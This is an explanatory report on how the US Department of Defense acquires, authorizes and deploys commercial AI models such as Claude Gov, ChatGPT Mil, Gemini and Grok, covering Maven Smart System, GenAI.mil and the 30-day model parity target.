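# Commercial foundation models and the pace of military AI adoption

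## What are these models, and how do armed forces buy them?

A general-purpose AI model is a program that learns from a wide range of text, images and other data and can then do many different tasks, from summarizing a report to writing software. OpenAI's ChatGPT, launched in late 2022, runs on such a model. Researchers also call these models foundation models, because developers build more specialized products on top of them, and call the most capable ones frontier models. *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026), a study for the Brennan Center for Justice at New York University, credits ChatGPT's success with spurring the US government to seek military uses for the technology.

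Governments paid for much of the research behind earlier military technologies. Commercial industry, by contrast, funds most AI development, and does so for civilian purposes, according to Bowne's doctoral thesis in law, *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security Through Collaborative Contracts* (2023). *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, cites Stanford University researchers who found that industry produced nearly 90 percent of notable new models in 2024, up from 60 percent a year earlier, and that corporate investment in AI exceeded $250 billion in 2024. The US Department of Defense requested about $1.8 billion for AI initiatives in fiscal year 2025, according to *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (Lugo and Davis, 2026). The two sums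 are not directly comparable, since some military AI spending is classified or included in other programs, but the gap is wide enough to explain why armed forces buy these models instead of building their own.

### From training to retirement

The companies that build these models, usually called laboratories, train them in two broad stages. In the first, a large cluster of specialized chips processes an enormous quantity of text. At each step the model predicts the next fragment, and a training procedure compares the prediction with the real text and slightly adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. In the second stage, the laboratory trains the model further on example answers, human ratings and tasks with checkable results, until it follows instructions reliably and declines certain kinds of requests.

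After testing, the laboratory launches the model on its own website, through an interface that lets customers' software send requests automatically, and often through the large cloud companies. A successor usually follows within months. The laboratory then withdraws the older version, because every model in service occupies expensive chips. Customers who built on the older version have to move to the new one. This sequence of training, launch, replacement and retirement is called the release cycle.

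Each new model release gives military customers abilities the last model lacked, but also makes some earlier testing out of date. Lugo and Davis note that a model's behavior can vary across inputs and operating conditions, so exhaustive testing is infeasible and checks have to continue throughout its service life. Military customers also risk choosing the wrong supplier. A senior official at the General Services Administration, which buys for the whole US government, warned GAO against committing to the AI equivalents of AltaVista and Ask Jeeves, two search engines that Google overtook.

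An armed force's control over a model depends partly on who holds the weights. With a closed model, the laboratory keeps them and customers send requests. The laboratory, or a cloud company acting for it, runs the model and can update or withdraw it. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights, run them on private machines and alter them by further training, and the laboratory cannot withdraw them. An armed force that uses open weights does not need a supplier's ongoing consent, but it has to find its own chips and engineers, and the best open models have generally trailed the best closed ones. As an intermediate arrangement, a laboratory can agree to install a closed model inside a government network. The Pentagon now wants both kinds. When it announced agreements with eight companies in May 2026, its chief technology officer, Emil Michael, described open source as "a new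 effort here at the department," according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026).

### Policy, contract and safeguards

People often confuse three things that can limit what a soldier or analyst does with a model. The usage policy is the laboratory's published list of what customers may and may not do, which the laboratory writes and can change on its own. The contract is a negotiated agreement between the seller and a particular buyer, and it may repeat the usage policy, make exceptions to it or set it aside entirely. The technical safeguards are the refusals that the laboratory trained into the model and the filters that screen requests and answers.

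A policy, a contract and a model's safeguards can conflict. Suppose a policy forbids some form of surveillance, the contract allows every lawful use, and the model refuses requests of that kind. The official then has a contractual right to an answer that the model won't give. If instead the contract forbids a use but no safeguard blocks it, the model does the work, and the breach may go unnoticed. Laboratories also adapt models for official users, and these government versions usually refuse fewer requests than the public ones. Claude Gov, which Anthropic built for national security customers, is an example.

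AI companies and the Pentagon have emphasized different limits on military use of the models. In its announcement of a Pentagon award in 2025, Anthropic cited "strict usage policies" as one reason its model Claude was suitable for sensitive national security work. The Pentagon, as Toh and Ayoub report, insists that it should be "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, stressed safeguards, telling staff in February 2026 that the government would let the company build its own "safety stack", a layered set of protections around the model, according to Fortune's *OpenAI in talks with Pentagon after Anthropic blowup* (2026).

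### Buyers and sellers

The main buyer discussed here is the Pentagon, or US Department of Defense, which the administration has called the Department of War since September 2025. In 2022 the department created the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) to merge several AI efforts under the Secretary of Defense and act as a central hub (Breaking Defense, 2025). The CDAO signs agreements with laboratories and gives other parts of the department access to models, but the services also have their own projects. The Army runs a workspace for language models, and the Air Force worked with an outside institute to develop a chatbot similar to ChatGPT.

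The sellers are AI laboratories and cloud companies. The laboratories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Elon Musk's xAI (which makes the Grok model), Meta and the French company Mistral. The cloud companies own the data centers where the models run. In 2022 the Pentagon gave Google, Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services a cloud contract worth up to $9 billion, so Google both makes models and hosts other people's software.

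Integrators are the contractors that build a laboratory's model into a larger military system. The best known is the data analytics company Palantir, which took part in Project Maven, a pilot the Pentagon started in 2017 to pick out people and objects in drone and satellite footage. Maven has since become a permanent program. Its software, the Maven Smart System, combines satellite images, radar, phone location data and other sources, and helps staff choose targets. By mid-2025 Palantir had integrated Claude into work on classified networks, and Amazon's cloud hosted the Claude Gov models. An analyst's question might therefore pass through the products of three companies, and the laboratory may have no direct contract with the analyst's unit.

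### Prototype agreements and the awards of July 2025

Most US government purchases follow the Federal Acquisition Regulation, a set of rules with standard clauses on matters such as accounting and intellectual property. Prototype agreements, legally called "other transaction agreements", are not subject to it. Congress first authorized them in 1989 for the Pentagon's advanced research agency and later extended them to the whole department. GAO's *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025) describes the parties as negotiating their own terms from a "blank sheet of paper". Two laboratories can therefore have different usage terms even when the Pentagon makes both awards on the same day.

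The Pentagon has to meet at least one of four conditions before it signs such an agreement:

- a company that does not typically do business with the government, or a nonprofit research institution, takes a significant part;
- all the significant participants are small businesses or companies of that unaccustomed kind;
- at least a third of the money comes from outside the federal government;
- a senior official finds that exceptional circumstances justify the agreement.

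The first condition is easier to meet than it sounds, since GAO's table of suppliers lists Microsoft as a nontraditional contractor. If the Pentagon held a competition for the prototype and the prototype succeeds, the Pentagon can order production from the same company without another competition.

Spending through these agreements (including those for production) rose from $1.8 billion in fiscal year 2016 to over $18 billion in 2024. In March 2025 Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth made them the default for programs on the Pentagon's main route for buying software. MITRE's *Expanding Other Transaction Authority* (2026) groups that order with other directives that together push the commercial sector to carry as much of the development and testing cost as possible. The agreements are more flexible than standard contracts, but oversight is weaker. GAO found that the Pentagon does not know how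 many prototypes led to production, and that 10 of 18 weapons programs it examined planned to return to standard contracts for production, partly to see the contractors' costs more clearly.

The laboratories came into this system through agreements that the CDAO (2025) announced on July 14, 2025. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI each received an award with a ceiling of $200 million to develop "agentic AI workflows", in which a model carries out a chain of steps instead of answering a single question. Albon (2025), in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*, noted that the department did not specify the missions. Anthropic said its two-year agreement included building prototypes that it would fine-tune, or train further, on the Pentagon's data.

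A ceiling is the most the government may spend, and it can spend far less. The Department of Defense's *Contracts For Jun. 16, 2025* (2025) lists OpenAI's agreement at $200 million, of which the Pentagon committed $1,999,998, or about one percent, at signing. Breaking Defense thought the award compared well with other big Pentagon technology contracts because its completion date was only a year away, while the others tend to spread a headline figure over many years and guarantee only a small part of it. But by the end of March 2026, HigherGov's *HQ08832590012*, a commercial database's page on the agreement, showed an end date of June 2027 and a total commitment still at about $2 million, which weakens the contrast. OpenAI may have earned more through other contracts, but the $200 million figure is a poor measure of how much the Pentagon bought.

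### Permission to run on a military network

Even after the armed forces sign an agreement for a model, it needs a security authorization before it can handle military data. The Pentagon grades cloud services by the sensitivity of the data they may hold. These grades, called impact levels, appear in the *Cloud Computing Mission Owner Security Requirements Guide* (2025) from the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which evaluates cloud services for the Pentagon.

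| Impact level | Data | Conditions or status |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Unclassified, without special controls | Traffic runs over the provider's ordinary internet connection |
| 4 | Controlled unclassified information | Connection through a Pentagon-controlled access point |
| 5 | Controlled information that needs extra protection; unclassified national security systems | As for level 4, with stricter controls |
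| 6 | Classified, up to Secret | Only government clouds that stand alone or connect to Secret networks |
| 7 | The most highly classified systems | A semi-official label, outside DISA's guide |

Approval comes in two steps. DISA grants the cloud service a provisional authorization at a given level, confirming that it meets the Pentagon's requirements. Google Cloud, for example, holds one at level 5. The office that wants to use the service then needs an authority to operate for its own system, and a designated official must accept the remaining risk. So a model can be available on an approved cloud while a command still lacks permission to use it.

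Military use of these models differs greatly by security level. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general chatbot platform for unclassified work, opened in December 2025. The department told the German broadcaster DW and other media that more than 1.3 million of its personnel used it in the first five months. The May 2026 agreements concerned the classified levels 6 and 7, where intelligence analysis and operational planning take place. DefenseScoop's *DOD expands classified AI work with 8 companies excluding Anthropic* (2026) quotes the Pentagon's description of their purpose as "lawful operational use". Anthropic was not included, after a public dispute with the department earlier in the year over the company's limits on military use.

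### What could set the pace

A pacing factor is the step that limits the speed of a whole process. If a laboratory launches a better model every four months and the security review of each one takes a year, the review is the pacing factor, and faster launches only lengthen the queue. If the review is cut to a week, the launches themselves may become the limit. Military adoption has several possible pacing factors, which may differ from one network or unit to another.

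If armed forces adopt each new model soon after its public launch, the laboratories' commercial release schedules effectively determine which models the military has.

Security approval and slow government contracting also delay adoption. Officials at all five agencies in GAO's 2026 review considered traditional purchasing poorly suited to the speed of AI development. Leaders at the Department of Veterans Affairs said an ordinary contract could take two years to award, by which time the technology was no longer innovative. The CDAO presented its July 2025 awards as proof that the Pentagon could buy much faster. But signing a contract quickly does not mean the software will be authorized quickly for a Secret network.

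Problems with data and computing may delay adoption even after approval. A model is of limited use to a headquarters whose record systems cannot exchange data, and in 2018 the Pentagon conceded that its "multiple disjointed and stovepiped information systems" were falling behind its needs. Classified clouds also need their own chips, because a Secret network cannot simply use spare capacity from the public internet.

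The last candidate is training and doctrine (the written principles by which forces organize and fight). Staff have to learn when to trust a model's answer, and commanders have to decide which tasks to hand over and who checks the result. The 1.3 million users of GenAI.mil had access to a chatbot, but their units may still have planned and fought much as they did before. All five agencies also told GAO that they lacked enough data scientists, software engineers and similar specialists to buy AI well, let alone evaluate it afterwards.

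This arrangement raises the questions of whether the laboratories set the pace through their launches or the state sets it through its approvals, funding and habits, and whether the laboratories' rules on military use hold when the customer is a government. A government that dislikes the terms can bargain or go elsewhere, as any customer can, but it can also exclude the supplier from its systems or change the law that defines a "lawful" use.

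## How does a commercial model reach a military network?

A general-purpose model goes through about six steps between its public launch and its use on a classified network. The laboratory adapts it for official users, a cloud company hosts it in data centers reserved for government work, and security officials authorize the arrangement. Government testers evaluate the model, an integrator connects it to a larger system, and staff learn to use it. The order varies, and some steps overlap.

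Anthropic's Claude is the best-documented example, because the company sued the Pentagon in March 2026 and the court filings recorded many details. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the facts that both sides agreed on. US intelligence and defense agencies started using Claude in 2024. That November, Palantir announced that it would bring Claude to classified networks, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a guide from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The Pentagon began using Claude Gov, the government version, in March 2025.

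### Adapting the model

Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) explains that the public version of Claude can be a poor fit for intelligence work because its ordinary guardrails may lead it to refuse classified material. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had a similar problem in 2025, when the commercial model refused some of its prompts. Anthropic and its partners then arranged access better suited to the agency's work.

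Anthropic announced Claude Gov in June 2025 and said it had designed the models around direct feedback from government customers. It said they refuse less when handling classified information and are better at reading intelligence and defense documents, working in languages important to national security and interpreting cybersecurity data. It published no test scores with the announcement, so outsiders could not tell how large the improvements were. Agencies had deployed the models before the announcement. Nextgov/FCW's *Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus* (2025) quoted a person familiar with the models who said they could run in top-secret environments. In August 2025 Anthropic and the General Services Administration agreed to offer Claude Gov to civilian agencies, Congress and the courts.

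Claude Gov also has lighter safeguards. Anthropic's commercial service has filters that can intervene when a conversation looks harmful, whereas Claude Gov has a monitor that records a risk score for each prompt but cannot block anything. Claude Gov's usage policy also had fewer restrictions, and permitted offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence.

### Clouds and clearances

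An analyst on a Secret network cannot send a question over the internet to Anthropic's servers, so a copy of the model has to run inside the network, on chips that a cloud company or the government has installed there. The two sides agreed in court that Anthropic's part in this was limited to providing the model to the Pentagon or to a main contractor.

The Pentagon checks the company as well as the software. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which vets contractors, granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after an 18-month process. The clearance lets a company support classified projects but does not authorize any particular product. In June 2025, the General Services Administration and the Pentagon authorized Claude for Impact Levels 4 and 5, which cover sensitive unclassified data, and for FedRAMP High, the strictest level in the civilian government's cloud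 program.

This authorization came three months after the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, which Anthropic offered only to people working in classified environments. Claude therefore reached classified networks before officials had cleared it for the most sensitive unclassified ones. This is possible because an authorization covers a particular hosting environment, and a model does not have to be cleared for each level in order. Palantir and Amazon already had approved systems on classified networks, and a laboratory that partners with such companies can deploy its models through those systems.

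### Why a new version replaces the old one whole

Anthropic cannot update a deployed Claude model the way engineers update conventional software, by correcting one piece of code and leaving the rest alone. Training spreads a model's abilities across billions of weights, and even a little further training shifts many of them at once, sometimes affecting tasks that nobody meant to change. Anthropic therefore has to train a new model, which completely replaces the old one.

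When an analyst asks a question, the computer converts the words into numbers and combines them with the model's weights to calculate an answer. The weights do not change until the model is replaced, so the model learns nothing lasting from the exchange.

A model with fixed weights can still give different answers from one month to the next. The surrounding software supplies fresh documents, sensor data and instructions with each request, and the integrator can alter all of these without changing the weights. The model's built-in knowledge also goes out of date, since it ends where the training data ends.

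In a March 2026 memorandum, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, warned of "drift", in which Claude could degrade as Anthropic introduced new data. Judge Lin's order treats it as undisputed that a deployed Claude model cannot degrade or change by itself and that Anthropic cannot alter it or shut it down. Anthropic could change the model's behavior only by supplying a new model, which the Pentagon could test before accepting.

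### Testing each replacement

A new model may differ from its predecessor in any respect, so the old version's good record is weak evidence about the new one. Suppose the old model summarized intercepted messages accurately, and the new one is better at mathematics but omits place names more often. Only a test on such messages would reveal the problem.

The cloud companies and the Pentagon therefore test the security of each new Claude model and evaluate its behavior before the Pentagon approves it for operations. Evaluators write prompts that imitate real tasks, then compare the answers with model baselines and human responses. Anthropic responds to feedback but does not perform or supervise the evaluation. This account is based on evidence that Anthropic submitted and the government did not rebut. The evidence establishes that the tests take place, but not how demanding they are.

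An official must then accept the remaining risk. For the Maven Smart System and its cloud, that official used to work at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyzes satellite images and maps. A March 2026 directive from Deputy Secretary of Defense Steve Feinberg moved the responsibility to the Pentagon's research and engineering office (DefenseScoop, 2026). Michael heads that office, so he now both negotiates with the laboratories and oversees security approval for the system that runs their models. Experts told DefenseScoop that Maven's growing use made transparency and oversight more important. The Pentagon declined to explain how the handover differed from an earlier one in 2023, citing operations security.

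### The routes of OpenAI, Google and xAI

OpenAI's models first reached military networks through Microsoft, which sells them as part of its Azure cloud. Phillips (2025), a Microsoft executive, reported in *Azure OpenAI Service now authorized for all U.S. Government data classification levels* that the service gained approval for Impact Levels 4 and 5 in September 2024 and for Microsoft's Top Secret cloud in early 2025. The Defense Information Systems Agency authorized it for Secret data in February 2025. Phillips also named Palantir as an early adopter in the Secret and Top Secret clouds.

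This seems to conflict with later descriptions of Claude's position. Anthropic's complaint said Claude was reportedly the only frontier model on the Pentagon's classified systems, and Michael said the department had been "single-threaded" on one AI supplier. Perhaps the simplest explanation is that officials had approved OpenAI's models for classified clouds, but few military systems there used them. Authorization lets a command use a model, but someone still has to pay for it and connect it to the command's software.

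OpenAI signed a classified agreement with the Pentagon only in February 2026. It had held back because it did not think its safeguards were ready, according to OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). The arrangement differs from Claude's in how the model runs. OpenAI deploys only through the cloud and supplies no copies for edge devices, such as drones or vehicles in the field. It runs and updates the filters around the model itself, so the filters can change while the model's weights stay fixed. Engineers with security clearances help the government use the model. In March, Reuters reported that OpenAI would also sell to defense agencies through Amazon's cloud, for classified and unclassified work. By late June, Amazon had approval to offer several OpenAI models at Impact Levels 4 and 5, according to AWS's *OpenAI GPT, OpenAI GPT OSS, and NVIDIA Nemotron models on Amazon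 Bedrock* (2026).

Google needed no outside cloud company. It sells an "air-gapped" version of its cloud, cut off from the internet, and Palmer (2025), a Google vice president, announced in May 2025 that this product had gained authorization for Secret data. But Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026) reported that the Pentagon did not agree to use Google's models for classified work until April 2026, when the two sides amended their contract. Their talks also covered extra racks of processors and the first installation of Google's own AI chips at classified sites, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google and Pentagon in talks to run custom AI chips*.

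xAI came in through the unclassified portal. Department of War's *The War Department to Expand AI Arsenal on GenAI.mil With xAI* announced the agreement in December 2025. When Grok went live on August 31, 2026, the Pentagon presented it as a product of Starshield AI; Starshield is the government brand of SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company.

SpaceX, OpenAI and Google were also among the eight companies in the May 2026 agreements for classified networks. The companies would provide resources to deploy their products, according to the Department of War's *The War Department Announces Agreements with Leading AI Companies*. Some were still finalizing their contracts, Breaking Defense reported, and the Pentagon gave no dates for when their models would be available.

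### Maven Smart System

The most prominent use of these models on classified networks is inside the Maven Smart System. Google, an early partner in Project Maven, withdrew in 2018 after employees protested, and Palantir took its place soon afterwards. The Smart System draws on other work still under way in Project Maven, such as software that recognizes targets in images.

Analysts used to work with too much data spread across several disconnected systems, including paper printouts from terminals in different locations. Maven combines the sources on one map. At US Central Command, which covers the Middle East, it drew on 179 data sources in 2024.

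CSIS describes how a strike proceeds in the Pentagon's public demonstrations:

1. Computer-vision models, which developers train to recognize particular objects, scan live video and draw a yellow box around each possible target.
2. Analysts check the labels, and a user selects a target.
3. The software compares the aircraft or other weapons available nearby by time to strike, distance and fuel.
4. The user chooses one, orders the strike and then watches the result through drone or satellite feeds.

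Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that this work had previously taken eight or nine separate systems. In September, Croxton (2026) gave a similar estimate of "six, eight, ten" in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*.

Claude had a different job from the computer-vision models. A language model lets staff question the system in plain English, look for patterns across thousands of detections and develop possible courses of action. Palantir connects the language model through a layer called the Artificial Intelligence Platform. One of its tools works with documents that users upload, another provides assistants with access to an organization's own information, and a third lets people who cannot program build small functions that use the model. Language models also help with the slow process of deciding which intelligence the US may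 share with its allies.

The evidence for how much language models add is thin. An anonymous official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency told the journalist Katrina Manson that the models made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. In Army exercises in 2023 and 2024, a cell of roughly 20 people using Maven matched the performance of the 2003 Iraq war's targeting cell, which had more than 2,000 staff. But Palantir announced its partnership with Anthropic only in November 2024, so this result probably reflects the rest of the system. During the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran, US forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets, which CSIS puts at ten times what was possible before Maven. These figures measure speed and staffing, not how often the system or its users identified the wrong target.

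Palantir's commercial customers can choose a language model from a catalog, but Maven runs on classified networks, where few models were available. Claude supplied Maven's language functions until the Pentagon broke with Anthropic. Replacing it meant fitting other laboratories' models into networks that, in Michael's words, "take a lot of work to integrate on". In September 2026 Michael told reporters that all the Maven work had moved to other models months earlier (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He added that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok faster than both. Michael had led the Pentagon's side of the dispute with Anthropic, and he was relaying users' impressions.

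Maven began moving to permanent status in March 2026, when Feinberg ordered that it become a program of record, an approved program with its own place in the budget. Every combatant command (the headquarters that run US operations in each region) already used it by then, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). ArcaMax's fuller account of Feinberg's memo listed rigorous testing standards and clear accountability among the benefits of the new status, which suggests that Maven reached all of these headquarters before such standards were fully in place. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon appoints new Maven Smart System program director* (2026) reported that some sources questioned the early impact of the effort to make Maven central to command and control.

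NATO's version of the Maven Smart System needed a separate security accreditation for the alliance's classified networks. It received the accreditation and reached full operating capability in June 2026, according to *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO* (Rozouvan, 2026).

Mike Clowser, who leads the Army's training plan for Maven, said the Army was fielding the system so fast that training had to follow as quickly as possible. In February 2026 the Army held a week-long course for instructors, who were to introduce Maven in their own organizations. It also began work on a standardized eight-hour course for operators, according to the U.S. Army's *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system* (2026).

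### GenAI.mil

GenAI.mil, the portal for unclassified work, handles information up to Impact Level 5. The Pentagon opened it to all of its roughly three million service members, civilian employees and contractors. Google's Gemini for Government was the first model on it. The software searches documents and the web and passes relevant material to the model along with the user's question. The Department of War said this greatly reduced false answers.

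The Pentagon had planned to add Claude, ChatGPT and Grok soon after Gemini. Its dispute with Anthropic ended the plan for Claude, according to Vincent's *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (2026). ChatGPT and Grok both arrived on August 31, 2026. ChatGPT Mil, the military edition of ChatGPT, offers chat, file uploads, shared projects and customized assistants. The Department of War described its purpose as document-heavy work in planning, policy, logistics and administration. OpenAI does not use the Pentagon's data to train its public models, according to its *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026). The Department of War said Grok's edition adds a choice of faster or more thorough answers and reusable "playbooks" that record how a unit does a task.

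Putting several models behind one login lets staff choose among them. In Nextgov/FCW's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026), a defense official said Gemini was better for searching and ChatGPT for writing. But the portal offers less than the commercial products do. One official told Vincent that a personal Claude subscription at home could do in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. GenAI.mil did not let this official connect other software, build agents or use AI inside an email inbox. In May, however, the Department of War had said users had already deployed hundreds of thousands of agents on the platform. The Pentagon may count a saved assistant with standing instructions as an agent, while this official seems to have wanted software that could act across other programs.

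To get the tools into daily work, the Pentagon set up a GenAI.mil Task Force under two captains, one from the Army and one from the Air Force. The task force places technical experts in units such as the 82nd Airborne Division to help staff fit AI into their existing procedures, according to *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon’s AI Transformation* (Collins, 2026). Some managers also push their staff to use AI. Another official told Vincent that staff could not bring work into the office for review unless they had run it through AI at least once.

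## How long after public release does the military get a model?

Since January 2026 the Pentagon's target has been 30 days. Secretary Pete Hegseth set it in an AI strategy memorandum issued on January 9 (Department of War, 2026). He directed the CDAO, the department's central AI office, to agree on a schedule with suppliers that "enables the latest models to be deployed within 30 days of public release", and made the target "a primary procurement criterion for future model acquisition". The Pentagon renamed the CDAO the Super Intelligence Office in November 2026 (Soldier Systems Daily, 2026).

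### Model parity and the speed metrics

Hegseth called the goal "AI Model Parity". A military network has parity when its users can use the same generation of model as the public. He reasoned that frontier models improve so quickly that the department "cannot be working off models that are months or years old". He also wanted commands at every level to be able to receive rapid updates, each of which needs new checks.

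Hegseth's order does not define "deployed", so a supplier might count as on time when its model reaches the unclassified portal, even if the Secret version follows months later. It also sets no penalty for missing the date and no method for scoring a bidder's record. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda*, a law firm's briefing for defense contractors, predicted that contract awards may come to depend more on how often a supplier updates its models. It expected suppliers' willingness to support all lawful military uses, which Hegseth's memorandum also demanded, to count as well. Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD's AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026) singled out the 30-day instruction as striking in what was otherwise the department's third such strategy in four years.

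The strategy's speed metrics apply to projects, not to individual models. Hegseth named seven "pace-setting projects", among them GenAI.mil and Agent Network, which develops AI agents for battle management. For each, the CDAO must measure "deployment velocity" and "operational cycle-time" and report monthly to the deputy secretary and to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. The memorandum contains no formula for either metric, but the first seems to mean how fast new software reaches users, and the second how long a project takes to complete one round of use, feedback and revision. A second set of metrics covers usage and effect on missions, and Hegseth wanted future funding to depend mainly on those. A team could therefore report quick cycles and many users with an outdated model. Hegseth did not order the CDAO to publish any of the figures.

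### Dates by model

Checking the rule requires knowing when a version launched publicly and when that same version reached a military network. Government editions make this difficult. For example, the Department of War announced ChatGPT Mil without naming the GPT version it uses. In the table, dashes mark steps without a documented date.

| Model | Public release | First available on unclassified networks | First available on classified networks | Delay in days |
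|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's models on Microsoft's cloud | Late 2022 (ChatGPT) | September 2024 | February 2025 (Secret) | At least 610 (unclassified) and 763 (Secret) |
| Claude | — | June 2025 | By March 2025 (Claude Gov) | — |
| Gemini for Government on GenAI.mil | — | December 9, 2025 | — | — |
| A later Gemini version | — | — | — | 4 or fewer, according to an official |
| ChatGPT Mil on GenAI.mil | — | August 31, 2026 | — | 203, counted from the partnership announcement |
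| Grok on GenAI.mil | — | August 31, 2026 | — | At least 243, counted from the supply agreement |

The Microsoft row predates the 30-day rule. The figures of 610 and 763 days are minimums, because they run from the last day of 2022 to the first day of the month of each approval. They cover the whole family of models, so a version that OpenAI released in the meantime had a shorter wait.

The best evidence that the Pentagon can meet its own rule comes from The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article. An unnamed official said the department had recently integrated a version of Gemini within four days of its commercial release. Pentagon officials also maintained that the military had kept immediate access to the world's most advanced AI systems. The article does not identify the Gemini version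 or the network, and "integrating" a model may not mean opening it to every user. The official chose the example, so it is weak evidence about the typical delay. When the article appeared in mid-August, ChatGPT and Grok were still not available on GenAI.mil.

The four-day figure is still plausible. Google had supplied GenAI.mil since December, so its engineers could put a new version into an environment that officials had already approved. Adding a new supplier seems to take the Pentagon many months, while updating an existing supplier's model may take days. Hegseth's order for a regular "cadence" with vendors fits these updates much better than it fits the first model from a new supplier.

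### The wait for ChatGPT

On February 9, 2026, 31 days after Hegseth's memorandum, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would join GenAI.mil. Later that month a senior defense official promised several new models "very, very soon", according to MeriTalk's *DOD Surpasses 1.1M AI Users, Preps New Model Rollouts* (2026). By mid-June the launch was expected in early July, according to Kelley and Konkel's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT to debut on GenAI.mil in ‘early July’* (2026). The Pentagon opened ChatGPT Mil to its staff on August 31, about eight weeks later than forecast and 203 days after the announcement. Federal agencies had been able to use a separate edition, ChatGPT Gov, since at least January 2025, according to Digital Watch's *ChatGPT set to join Pentagon’s GenAI.mil platform*.

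How far behind the public this left military users depends on which version the engineers installed, which is unclear from the Pentagon's announcement. Suppose a laboratory releases a new version every 60 days, and engineers begin work on one released on the day of the announcement. By the time the military receives it on day 203, the laboratory has released three newer versions, on days 60, 120 and 180. If the engineers can switch to the newest version just before the military launch, military users wait just as long but receive the latest public version.

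The same arithmetic limits what the 30-day rule can achieve. If versions appear every 60 days and each takes 30 days to arrive, military users have the newest public model only half the time. If versions appear every 30 days, those users are always one version behind. According to Vincent, Michael told reporters in September that the leading model changes every month, "maybe every week", and concluded that the Pentagon needs several suppliers at once, since a force that depends on one laboratory falls behind whenever that laboratory does.

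### Causes of delay

A former defense official told Nextgov/FCW that preparing a frontier model for GenAI.mil is "arduous". Engineers have to find the computing power, keep track of users and their security conditions, compile the data the model will use and anticipate the requests it will receive. The Defense Information Systems Agency builds this environment, and the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles signals intelligence and protects government networks, looks for ways attackers might get in or the model might get out. Work on ChatGPT Mil began in February, so these steps took roughly as long as the wait after public release.

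Google's model arrived much faster. *GenAI.mil and Three Implications for National Security's AI Era* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, reports that the platform debuted 54 days after the order to launch it. Google ran its own approved cloud, and the secretary personally backed the project. Either could explain much of the difference.

The paperwork for an authority to operate, the formal permission to run a system, can take far longer. Cameron Stanley, the head of the CDAO, said in June 2026 that the process can last up to two years, so AI models may be out of date before they reach users (Edwards, 2026, *Cameron Stanley*). At one new version every 60 days, a model would be 12 versions old after a two-year review. The department is testing AI agents that would draft the compliance documents, which could save much of the typing, but an official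 still has to judge the evidence and accept the risk. Hegseth's memorandum relied more on reciprocity, under which one office accepts another's authorization instead of repeating the review.

A shortage of suitable computers adds to the wait on classified networks. Michael said in June that the Pentagon cannot just rely on commercial cloud providers for this work, according to DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says* (2026). The department has requested close to $30 billion for fiscal year 2027 to buy AI supercomputers and modernize the infrastructure that powers them. Michael also worried that local opposition would slow data center construction in the United States, while China faces no such resistance. Hegseth's strategy called for GenAI.mil to operate "at all classification levels", but in late June Stanley still described the higher levels as planned.

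Disputes with suppliers can cause delays that no technical reform would shorten. The break with Anthropic kept Claude off GenAI.mil, and on September 10, about six months after the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk, Michael estimated that about 90 percent of classified work had moved to other models. The department can still make exceptions to its own ban when the need seems urgent enough. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that the NSA kept "experimental" access to versions of Mythos, an Anthropic model unusually good at finding software vulnerabilities. Officials there had argued that losing it would make it far harder for the agency to find and patch weaknesses in the Pentagon's own systems.

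### GenAI.mil's user figures

GenAI.mil opened on December 9, 2025, and Hegseth emailed the workforce an invitation to try it, according to Lopez's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*. Michael said the department had only 80,000 AI users then because staff did not know where to find the tools or what the rules allowed. The Department of War's *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership* reported that the platform passed one million unique users within two months. By then, five of the six military branches had made it their main AI platform, according to DefenseScoop's *5 out of 6 military branches have elevated GenAI.mil*.

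The count reached 1.2 million in April, according to DefenseScoop (2026), and 1.5 million by June 12. Kelley (2026) reported almost 1.7 million at the start of July. Growth then seems to have stalled, since the Pentagon still reported just over 1.7 million on August 31, the day ChatGPT and Grok arrived. On September 24, Graham (2026) reported the most recent figure, more than 2 million users in one week.

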